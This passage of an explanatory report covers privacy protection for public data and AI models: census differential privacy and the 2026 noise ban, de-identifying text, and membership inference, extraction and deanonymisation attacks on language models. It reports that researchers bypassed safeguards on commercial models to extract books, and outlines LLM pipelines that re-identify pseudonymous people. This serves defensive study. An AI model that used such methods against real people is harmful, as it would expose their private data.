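Agencies call the total privacy loss they are willing to accept a privacy-loss budget. Critics object that once an agency has used up its budget, it can't publish anything more from the same data. The National Academies reply that any method has this limit, because enough accurate statistics will always expose the records, and that an agency can raise its budget if new statistics are worth the risk. Agencies that use the older methods can't see how close they are to the limit.

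Someone still has to set the privacy parameter in differential privacy, because the mathematics doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Privacy and data confidentiality methods* (2018) called setting it one of the method's practical challenges.

### The fight over the 2020 census

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the detailed 2020 census results, including those that states use to draw voting districts. Test versions in 2020 had a total ε of 4.5. After data users complained that the test results were too inaccurate, the Bureau settled on an ε of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing in June 2021, with a δ of one in ten billion.

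As a formal guarantee, an ε of 17.14 is very weak. It allows the odds that an attacker's suspicion is correct to multiply by about 28 million, which would turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty. The protection in practice was probably much better, because the Bureau divided the budget among many statistics, from national totals down to single blocks, and an attacker would have to combine them all almost perfectly to reach that limit. So the case for the system rests partly on tests with simulated attacks, and less on the guarantee itself.

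Some critics doubted that the threat had ever been serious. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared the Bureau's early reconstruction with random guessing. A census block often has someone of any common age and sex, so an invented record will often match a real person. They found that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches, and likened the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

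The 2023 paper by Abowd and colleagues was largely a reply to the objection that chance could explain the attack's success. It looked at 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, in blocks that the attack had reconstructed perfectly. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people, but the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. This seems a convincing answer to the objection. It doesn't settle how much harm would follow, since many people's neighbours already know their race.

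The critics had a stronger case on accuracy. The noise produced some absurd results for individual blocks, such as children living without adults. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Alabama sued to block the new system but the case was dropped, and that states across the country drew their districts with the noisy data. The state totals that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress had no noise.

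### The 2026 ban on noise

The critics have since won, at least for now. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bans "noise infusion" in everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means giving less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. They may suppress numbers only as a last resort. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect at once and without public comment.

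The ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, because the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts all of them as noise. The Bureau can therefore no longer use swapping, its main method in 2010. In *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen think the order brings the rules closer to those of the 1980 census.

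The department says that indiscriminate use of noise undermined confidence in its statistics, though its spokesperson did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce detail in the 2030 redistricting data, and that most mapmakers would probably find the data unusable. He is defending his own system, but his 2023 paper had already tested some alternatives. It found that swapping more records did not stop reconstruction, and that partial suppression ruined the data for redistricting.

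Agencies can sometimes use less noise without publishing less data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was about to adopt noise infusion when the order arrived. It switched to aggregation and rounding, which it says lets it publish more data while still protecting companies. However, its statistics about firms are very different from a count of every person on every block.

The disruption has so far been smaller than many people feared. In August the Census Bureau (2026) could not say when it would publish the year's results from the American Community Survey, its main annual survey of households, but it released them on 29 October. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to publish the survey's five-year results, which cover much smaller areas, in January 2027. The previous edition also came out in January. The Bureau expects the survey to comply fully only by 2029,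 and plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new president could revoke the order before that census.

The order makes an exception for outside researchers who work in the research data centres. They may still use other methods, including noise, if they state that their views are their own. A university team could presumably train a model with differential privacy on census records and ask to release it. The Bureau itself might not be allowed to publish the same model, because the training adds noise, although the order doesn't mention models.

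### Removing names from text

All these methods depend on knowing where the sensitive facts are. Incomes in a table are in the income column, but in a letter or a court ruling they could be anywhere. Rounding to the nearest five also works only on numbers, so an agency can't use it to protect facts stated in words.

The usual approach is to find identifiers and replace them. Software finds phone numbers and identity numbers by their patterns, and a language model trained on labelled examples finds names and addresses. The program then substitutes a label such as "[name]" or an invented name. If it uses invented names and misses a real one, readers can't tell which name is real.

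Small error rates add up here too. If a program catches 99% of identifiers and its misses are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of catching every identifier in a document that contains 50. About 39% of such documents would still have at least one identifier left.

The builders of the Dutch GPT-NL corpus checked their software by hand on 100 documents. Van Oort and colleagues report finding some harmless text replaced by mistake but no personal data left in. They add that, with so few documents checked, personal data could remain elsewhere in the corpus.

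If 3% of documents contained personal data that the software had missed, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. The check therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The corpus includes more than 750,000 Dutch court rulings. At 2.95%, the highest rate the check allows, about 22,000 of them would contain missed personal data.

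This calculation assumes the 100 documents were a random sample representative of the rulings, but Van Oort and colleagues don't say which collections they came from. The true number is probably much lower, because Dutch courts already remove the parties' names before publishing, but a sample of 100 can't show that. To establish with the same confidence that no more than one ruling in 10,000 has missed data, someone would have to check about 30,000 rulings and find nothing. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, which is feasible for a national project. Even if they found nothing, up to 75 rulings could expose someone.

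### When the context identifies someone

Even a program that removed every name would leave the story, which can identify a person. Imagine a ruling about a former alderman who sued his village after it refused him a permit for a riding school. Anyone from the village would know who he is, and a stranger could find him in the minutes of the council meeting that refused the permit. The GPT-NL corpus contains 2.3 billion tokens of court rulings and 14.1 billion of municipal council papers. The minutes are harmless by themselves, and the ruling may be too, but a reader can combine them to identify him. This is the same problem as differencing, except that there are no numbers a computer could subtract in advance to detect it.

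Formal guarantees are also weaker when the same person appears in many documents. Brännvall and colleagues note that differential privacy can cover a single record or all of a person's data. With text, documents are much easier to count than people. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per document and a man appears in eight documents, his protection is only ε = 8, the level at which a 1% suspicion can rise to 97%. To protect him better, the builders would have to know which documents are about him, and removing names makes that harder.

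Until recently, connecting such clues took a skilled person hours, which protected most people because nobody would bother. Language models can now do this work with little human effort.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested whether masked identifying details could be recovered in biographies, court rulings and clinical notes. Their system searched a collection of background documents for relevant passages, which a language model then used to fill in the masked words one after another. It recovered up to 80% of them, and did better with more background material, which a state supplies when it publishes many kinds of documents about the same people.

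Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, identified interviewees without a prepared collection. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with professionals, including scientists, about how they use AI. Using widely available models that could search the web, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and so to their authors. Scientists are easy to identify this way because their work is online under their own names, while most people in a court archive have left fewer traces.

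The largest test used pseudonymous posts. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts personal clues from someone's posts, searches for people with similar clues, and has a model compare the best candidates. In one experiment, the system matched users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. Across the experiments, it found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it proposed were right. At that rate, a search for 1,000 people would identify 680 correctly and produce about 76 false matches. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy. A false match could also lead to an innocent person being blamed for something in another person's file.

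People in anonymised court rulings may be harder to identify. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, in *Anonymity at Risk?* (2024), found that the models of the time mostly failed to name people in anonymised Swiss rulings, although they did much better with Wikipedia articles. A judge's summary has few of the habits and asides that identify the writer of a forum post. But those models were far weaker than today's, so the result is limited evidence of what a current model with web search could do.

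Governments can use the same models for defence. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model guess personal details from a text and another rewrite whatever gave them away, repeating this until the guesses got worse. They found that this protected people better than standard software for removing personal details and left the text more useful. The method suits forum comments better than court rulings, where changing the facts of a case can change what the ruling means. It also protects only against attackers no better than the model doing the guessing. Brännvall and colleagues point out more generally that an attempt to identify someone may fail only because it was too weak.

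Under the draft European guidelines, data that were once anonymous should count as personal again if better techniques or new information make it feasible to identify someone. This is a particular problem for a published corpus because a public body cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall published model weights, and anyone with a copy can run newer models on it to try to identify people.

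## What can a trained model reveal about people in its training data?

A public body worried about re-identification could keep its corpus of court rulings or hospital records private and release only a model trained on it. How well this protects people depends on how much of any one record the weights retain and whether an outsider can extract it.

### Why models retain some records

During training, the software measures how badly the model predicted each passage. This measure, called the loss, is low when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that came next. Training lowers the loss mostly by teaching the model general knowledge. After training on thousands of discharge letters, a model will predict "mg" after the dose of a drug, which reveals nothing about any patient. But no general pattern predicts the last six digits of a patient's phone number. Training can lower the loss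 on those digits only by making them more likely after that patient's name, and to the extent that it does so, the weights store the number.

A model usually can't reproduce a passage it was trained on only once, because each training step changes the weights only slightly and later text changes them again. Diwan, Wang and Alabi note in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that text that occurs only once in the training data can almost never be extracted. A phone number that appears at the foot of 500 council letters is much more likely to be extracted.

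Unusual records are also more exposed. A model can predict a routine record from thousands of others like it, but training on an unusual one changes the model more. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that the examples an attacker could most easily recognise as training data tended to be longer and to contain rarer words.

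The effect of model size on leakage depends on the amount of training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million examples, the larger models leaked more. When they increased the data along with model size, as developers often do, the pattern disappeared, and a model with 85 million weights leaked more than one with a billion. This suggests that the risky case is a large model trained on a small dataset, such as a disease registry.

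### What an attacker can learn

A trained model can leak information about people in its training data in three ways. In extraction, an attacker gets the model to output text or records from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and works out from the model's behaviour whether the training data included it. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record, such as a person's age and prescriptions, and uses the model to guess a missing part, such as a diagnosis.

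Membership inference can reveal something new about a person even though the attacker already has the person's record. Suppose 1,000 of a region's million adults are on its HIV registry, and the health ministry releases a model trained on their hospital histories to predict complications. An insurer has a man's hospital history, which doesn't mention HIV. If the insurer can establish that his history was in the training data, it knows he has HIV, even though the model has never output anything about him.

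What membership reveals depends on who is in the dataset. Someone who proved that a Dane was in the training data for life2vec would learn little more than that the person lived in Denmark in 2015. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the draft European guidelines on anonymisation treat membership as something that may itself reveal information about a person, or may be a first step towards other inferences.

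The attacker needs a record close to the one in the training data. Most strangers wouldn't have one, but insurers might, and so might criminals who have stolen a hospital's database.

### Extracting text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to output hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, some containing people's names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, despite its safeguards.

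The strongest recent evidence comes from books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They calculated how likely each model was to continue a passage with exactly the next 50 tokens, and counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in 1,000. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely.

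Hosting a model and filtering its answers doesn't reliably prevent people from extracting its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models. In their best runs they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now more than a year old.

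These results show how much a model can retain, but Harry Potter is a poor guide to the risk for a patient or a litigant. Copies and quotations of the book are all over the web, while a letter to a hospital probably exists in one place. In a government corpus, the text most at risk is text that recurs, such as a ruling that many other documents quote or a petition that appears in the papers of several councils. Removing duplicates before training is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't catch twenty different documents that each mention the same man's bankruptcy.

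### How a membership test works

The simplest membership test assumes that a record with a low loss was in the training data. It works badly because some records are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. For example, a healthy 30-year-old's annual check-ups would have a low loss in any good model of health records.

Better tests compare the record's loss in the target model with the loss expected if the model had never seen the record. The attacker trains a set of reference models, similar to the target, on different samples of data, so that some samples include the record and others don't. Suppose the record's loss averages 2.9 in the reference models trained without it and 2.7 in those trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A loss of 2.68 in the target model is then about 11 times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it didn't,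 assuming the losses follow a bell curve. A version that needs less computation uses only reference models trained without the record and checks whether the target's loss is suspiciously low by comparison.

One adult in 1,000 is on the HIV registry, so a factor of 11 would raise the man's chance of being on it, as estimated by an insurer with no other information, from 0.1% to only about 1.1%.

For the same reason, average accuracy is a poor measure of these tests. A blunt test might correctly classify 60% of people, whether or not they are on the registry. Across the region, it would flag 600 of the 1,000 patients and 399,600 other people, so almost none of the people it flagged would have HIV. A selective test might flag only ten of the patients and ten other people, so half of the people it flagged would have HIV. But on an even mix of members and non-members, the selective test would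 be right just 50.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the blunt test.

Researchers concerned about the risk to individuals therefore fix a very low false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and report the share of true members that the test finds at that rate. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025), a paper on how trusted research environments might check models, describes this as standard practice. Many papers still lead with an average called the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

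### Does membership inference work on large language models?

Several studies reported that membership inference attacks on large language models achieved AUCs of around 0.8. Duan, Suri and colleagues later found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the attacks often did little better than guessing in a fair comparison.

The earlier studies were flawed because they often used text published after a model's training ended as their non-members, so a test could succeed by recognising newer text. For example, a page about the 2024 Olympics can't have been in a corpus from 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, with no access to the model, did far better than the published attacks on the same benchmarks. Its own benchmark avoids the problem by comparing text used before a fixed point in a single training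 run with text used after it, since both come from the same source.

The sceptics' result had two possible explanations. Large models might reveal very little about which examples they were trained on, or the attacks might have been weak because reference models were too expensive to train. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and a billion weights, on up to 50 million examples each. With 128 reference models per attack, the attacks clearly beat guessing. But for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553.

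The attack was unreliable even on the examples it scored highest. Against one model, 713 of the top 1,000 were members, in a test where half of all examples were members. Evidence of that strength would raise the insurer's estimate from 0.1% to about 0.25%. Hayes and colleagues also couldn't extract the text of the members they had identified. For the most exposed one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A model can therefore reveal that it trained on a document even when it is very unlikely to reproduce the text.

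Attacks don't seem to work much better on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on a family of models with public training data, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. Scores rose as models grew from one billion weights to 13 billion, then levelled off at 32 billion. Curated mathematics was much easier to detect than other kinds of data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately let the texts inside and outside the training data differ in kind, scores moved by up to 0.42, more than enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

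The sceptics therefore seem to be right about an ordinary document that a large model is trained on only once. A model of health records is different because its builders have less data and usually train on it many times. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, repetition raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Fine-tuned models may be easier targets too. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that requires no reference training. It needs only the fine-tuned model's token probabilities and access to the model it started from. A ministry that fine-tuned a public model on its own records and released the weights would give attackers both.

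### Tests on health records

Two teams have tested models trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested for attribute inference by giving a model part of a patient's record, without any codes for a sensitive condition. They counted the patient as flagged if the model predicted that condition in more than 30% of its attempts. The model flagged no patients when given only facts such as age and sex. When given the first 50 codes in a record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions and was correct for 72% of them.

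An accurate prediction like this isn't necessarily a leak. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old whose record showed little besides a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues marked the second case for further investigation because they saw no relevant cue, though doctors associate falls with heavy drinking.

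In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 228,508 people. To separate memory from medical reasoning, they ran the same tests on patients in the training data and patients the model had never seen. In one test, on patients with depression, they gave the model the shortest opening of each patient's history that was unique to that patient and counted how often it went on to predict depression. At its best stage of training, the model did so 16.4% of the time for patients in its training data and 16.8% for patients it had never seen. Its predictions of depression therefore didn't seem to depend on having seen the patient's own record.

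The researchers also trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Nothing in a medical history can predict a random label, so the model could recover it only by memorising it. The AUC for recovering the label was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for everyone else. This shows some memorisation, but far too little to recover any one patient's label reliably.

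This is reassuring, though the model was small, with about 50 million weights, and Stibbe and colleagues say that their depression test can't rule out memorisation. They also deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients to check that their method could detect a serious problem. It recovered the labels almost perfectly. A competent team wouldn't choose to overtrain a model so badly, but a rare-disease registry may well have only 1,000 patients, and accidental overtraining is more likely with so few.

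### Training with differential privacy

Tests can only find leaks that somebody thought to look for. The alternative is to train the model with differential privacy, which limits what it can retain from any one example.

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the set of small changes to the weights that would most reduce the loss on that example, and then applies the average. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so noticeably affect the model. Private training first clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit, to cap each example's effect. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Finally, the developers calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* announces free software for each of these parts.

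The largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start was Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they cut its 13 trillion tokens of training data into sequences of 1,024, which makes nearly 13 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a one in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch. The noise was about 61% as large as the most that a single sequence could contribute, which is enough to obscure that sequence's effect. A pattern that thousands of sequences share adds up across the batch and remains detectable despite the noise. The total privacy loss was an ε of at most 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion.

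This guarantee puts a ceiling on every membership test, including tests that nobody has invented yet:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The formula is the definition of differential privacy, applied to the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". With ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags one outsider in 1,000 can find at most 0.74% of the members. If the HIV model had this guarantee for each patient, the selective test could not have found ten of them. At its false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, it could find at most 0.007% of members, or less than one patient in 1,000. With ε = 8 and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

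Private training greatly reduces a model's quality. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, from 2019. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues put private training about five years behind ordinary training. VaultGemma doesn't seem to have a larger successor yet, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page still described only the original model.

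Training with differential privacy also makes models less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported about 40% of the claims from VaultGemma, which was trained privately, and 50% of those from Gemma 3, which was not. The figure for GPT-2 was 39%, although the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when OpenAI built it.

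In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and with an ε of 13 or less the model didn't learn it even then. The models and datasets were small, and more data would help. But a hospital might want a model specifically to learn about rare conditions, and the noise that protects patients with those conditions also tends to keep the model from learning about the conditions.

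### Whom the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which rarely corresponds to one person. The Dutch court rulings in the GPT-NL corpus average about 3,000 tokens, so each would fill about three sequences, and the guarantee for a whole ruling would be ε = 6. For someone who appears in a thousand documents, it would be at least ε = 2,000, which is meaningless. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

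Google's team tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation. Diwan and colleagues instead tested more than 14,000 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public training corpus, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word. A Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights and no differential privacy completed 10.9%, so private training helped, but it reduced the rate by less than a third. These results don't violate Google's guarantee, which applies to each copy of a passage separately. For five copies together, ε is 10, which allows an attacker's odds to multiply by about 22,000.

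Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence where it is clear whose data is whose. Training then clips everything a person contributed as a single unit. National registers suit this well, because a model like life2vec already has one life history per person. But life2vec's data covers only about 2.3 million people, which is too few. With batches as large as VaultGemma's, each person would take part in nearly a quarter of the training steps, compared with one in 24,500 for each sequence in VaultGemma's training. To keep ε at 2, the developers would have to add far more noise or train the model far less.

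Sometimes an organisation needs protection, as with the dominance rule for business statistics. In joint scientific projects like the Genesis Mission, a company might contribute the results of years of work on a catalyst, and a hospital might not want its participation known. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out that one institution may contribute millions of related records, and that a privacy guarantee extended to cover them all becomes too weak to be useful. They propose a formal definition of privacy for a participating institution, but none of the arrangements they examine meets it.

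## Can a trained model be checked before release as a table is?

Training with differential privacy reduces accuracy so much that many public bodies will probably train models without it. They will then have to decide whether each model is safe to release. Trusted research environments make this decision about tables every working day, so the obvious plan is to check models the same way.

### What a checker does with a table

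Suppose the economist at the research data centre wants to take out a table of chronic illness by industry and age. An output checker, who should be trained and not involved in her project, first looks at how many people each figure describes. If a figure describes only three former miners under 35, the economist has to merge them with another group. The checker also looks for totals that one large firm dominates, and for earlier tables that a reader could subtract from this one. Brännvall and colleagues describe a 2019 practitioners' handbook that gives rules of thumb for tables, graphs and regression results but doesn't cover machine learning models.

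The check works because every number in a table describes a known group of people. Some models share this property. A simple regression that predicts hospital readmission from age, sex and three diagnoses has six weights, each summarising thousands of patients, so a checker can treat them much like six figures in a table.

A checker can't review a large neural network the way they would a table. Reading a model's 7 billion weights at one per second, day and night, would take about 222 years. Even then, no single weight describes any particular group, so the checker couldn't ask how many people are behind a weight of 0.0132. They would have to rely on risk estimates instead, and Ritchie and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that nobody had agreed what level of risk was acceptable.

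### Are weights an output?

In a study published in 2023, researchers interviewed twenty trusted research environments about trained models. Brännvall and colleagues report that the researchers found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing these models.

In the United States, staff at the research data centres review every output, but the rules apparently don't specify whether a model's weights are an output or just a computer file, so one reviewer might insist on checking a model that another would let through. One proposal would class the weights of any model trained on confidential microdata as a "confidential model" and keep them under controlled access until a disclosure review cleared them. It would require reviewers to check the model but doesn't include a method for doing so.

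The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted something close to this for human genomes in March 2025. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data, and the model's weights, as a "Data Derivative", so the contract that covers the data also covers the model. Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use. They may share it only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved for the data, and they can't keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. This settles for genomes the question that the education agency's licence left open about "derived files".

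The rule doesn't depend on any test, so a better attack can't defeat it. But it treats a small model trained with strong differential privacy the same as one that has memorised whole genomes, and keeps both out of ordinary clinics. It also covers only generative models, although models that classify patients can leak training data too.

NIH meant the rule to last only until it issued further guidance. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent leaks without holding back innovation. Replies were due by 16 July, but NIH does not seem to have issued the guidance since. In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would require controlled access for genomes, health records and several other kinds of human data, but the draft doesn't appear to include a rule for generative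 models.

### Checks before and after training

The British research project GRAIMatter made the first detailed recommendations for checking models in 2022. It proposed that the environment's own staff attack each model before release. Staff would withhold some of the data from the researchers, then run membership and attribute inference attacks on the finished model, comparing people in the training data with people whose data they had withheld. If staff choose the withheld group at random, the two groups differ only in whether the model trained on them. This avoids the flaw in the early studies of language models, where an attack could succeed just by recognising newer text.

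GRAIMatter also suggested quicker checks, such as whether the model is of a type that contains training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its stored data, so anyone who receives the model file also receives those patients' records. GRAIMatter considered such models generally unsuitable for release.

Another quick check is the size of the model's file, which ought to be orders of magnitude smaller than the training data. If a region has a history of 2,000 tokens for each of a million patients, the data take up 4 gigabytes at two bytes per token. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so it has room to store every history three times.

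Much better performance on the training data than on new patients is also a warning sign. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of the patients it trained on and 80% of everyone else. An attacker who guesses that a patient was in the training data whenever the diagnosis is right will flag 95% of the patients who were and 80% of those who were not. Blind guessing would, on average, flag both groups at the same rate, so the attacker gains a 15-point advantage. A small gap in accuracy is less informative, because it is an average and can hide a few patients whom the model has memorised.

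Quick checks can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. In GRAIMatter's experiments, many training settings that looked safe on one dataset were highly unsafe on another.

The software package SACRO-ML now automates much of this work. Before training, it warns researchers about settings outside the environment's limits. After training, it runs simulated attacks, including one that compares the model with reference models and a "worst-case" attack trained on the model's outputs for people the checker already knows were or were not in the training data. Few real attackers would have that advantage. It is therefore reassuring if the worst-case attack fails, but if it succeeds, the checker still has to judge whether an outsider could do the same.

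If a model is attacked only once it is finished and it fails, its builders have already spent the money, and they can only retrain it or restrict who uses it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads the checks over the whole project. Its framework, published in July, has six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It contains 28 statements of what people must, should or could do, each assigned to a role such as the researcher or the environment's operator. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how badly a leak would hurt people. Published weights of a model trained on an HIV registry would presumably belong in the top tier, and a model of hospital waiting times that stays with approved researchers would be near the bottom. The tiers matter because an attack with 128 reference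 models takes 128 extra training runs, and no environment can do that for every project.

Finland relies more on paperwork. Findata, the authority that handles requests to reuse Finnish health and social data, gives anyone who wants to export a model a 28-question form covering the model, its training data and performance, the privacy techniques used and its purpose. The form includes a question on whether anybody has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then assesses the risk of each model. This process takes little work and is probably enough for a simple regression on several thousand patients. For a large model it seems weak, because the applicant supplies the answers and wants the model released. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers be independent of both the developers and the decision to release, as they are when banks check their own risk models.

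### What the law asks a checker to show

In Europe the question is whether the model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous models.

Regulators and scholars have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights over their data can't extend to the model. Some legal scholars argue that a model is itself personal data if someone could realistically extract memorised personal data from it, which would affect every use of the model.

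The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves national regulators to assess models case by case. The likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for every person, and this includes the likelihood that a user obtains the data through questions, even by accident. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. If a public body can't document effective measures, a regulator may conclude that the body has broken the GDPR's accountability rule, even if no one has extracted any data.

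The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, add three criteria. "No Record Isolation" means no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. "No Linkage" means nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere. "No Inference" means nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular person that could affect that person, unless general knowledge or facts about the wider population could have supplied it. Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria and need further analysis if they fail any. A model's weights usually contain no separate records to isolate or match, so No Inference matters most for models.

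The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on someone's data by comparing a release made from all the data with one made without that person's records. In the Boston hospital tests, the model predicted alcohol abuse for the 48-year-old in 31% of its attempts. If a second model, trained without this patient, also did so about 31% of the time, the prediction would be ordinary medical reasoning. If the second model did so only 5% of the time, the first must have drawn on the patient's own record.

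Training is partly random, so a careful checker would want several models of each kind. Even with only one model per person, repeating the comparison for everyone in Stibbe and colleagues' study would take 228,508 training runs. Brännvall and colleagues regard a membership test that includes patients held back from training as a practical approximation, because it compares many people inside and outside the training data at once.

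The answer can also depend on who receives the model. In 2023 the Swedish data protection authority reported on two healthcare providers that wanted to train a shared model without exchanging patients' records. Each would have had the finished model and its own patients' data, and the authority could not rule out that one provider would use both to learn about the other's patients.

For the same reason, a model trained on anonymous data isn't always anonymous. A developer in a secure environment may be unable to identify the patients, but the model may then go to doctors, insurers or relatives who know a lot about some of them. Brännvall and colleagues argue that anonymity carries over to the model only if its recipients have no information or means that people in the secure environment lacked.

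A contract doesn't solve this. The terms of life2vec forbid using the model to extract individual records, but under the draft guidelines a public body could count such a promise only as a supplement to technical protection, since people can break or renegotiate contracts. The final guidelines may differ, as the draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

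### How much a clean test can miss

If a checker attacks a model and finds nothing, either the model is safe or the attack was too weak. The EDPB warns in its 2024 opinion that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

How much leakage a check finds depends heavily on the attack it uses. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack on a fine-tuned language model identified 18.9% of the training records at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 4.9% when its reference model had trained on similar data from another source. In Brännvall's own work with images, an attack found 12.9% of the training records with 64 reference models and between 2.7% and 9.2% with eight, depending on how it estimated the spread of the results. A checker who uses fewer reference models to save money on computing can therefore make the same model look several times safer.

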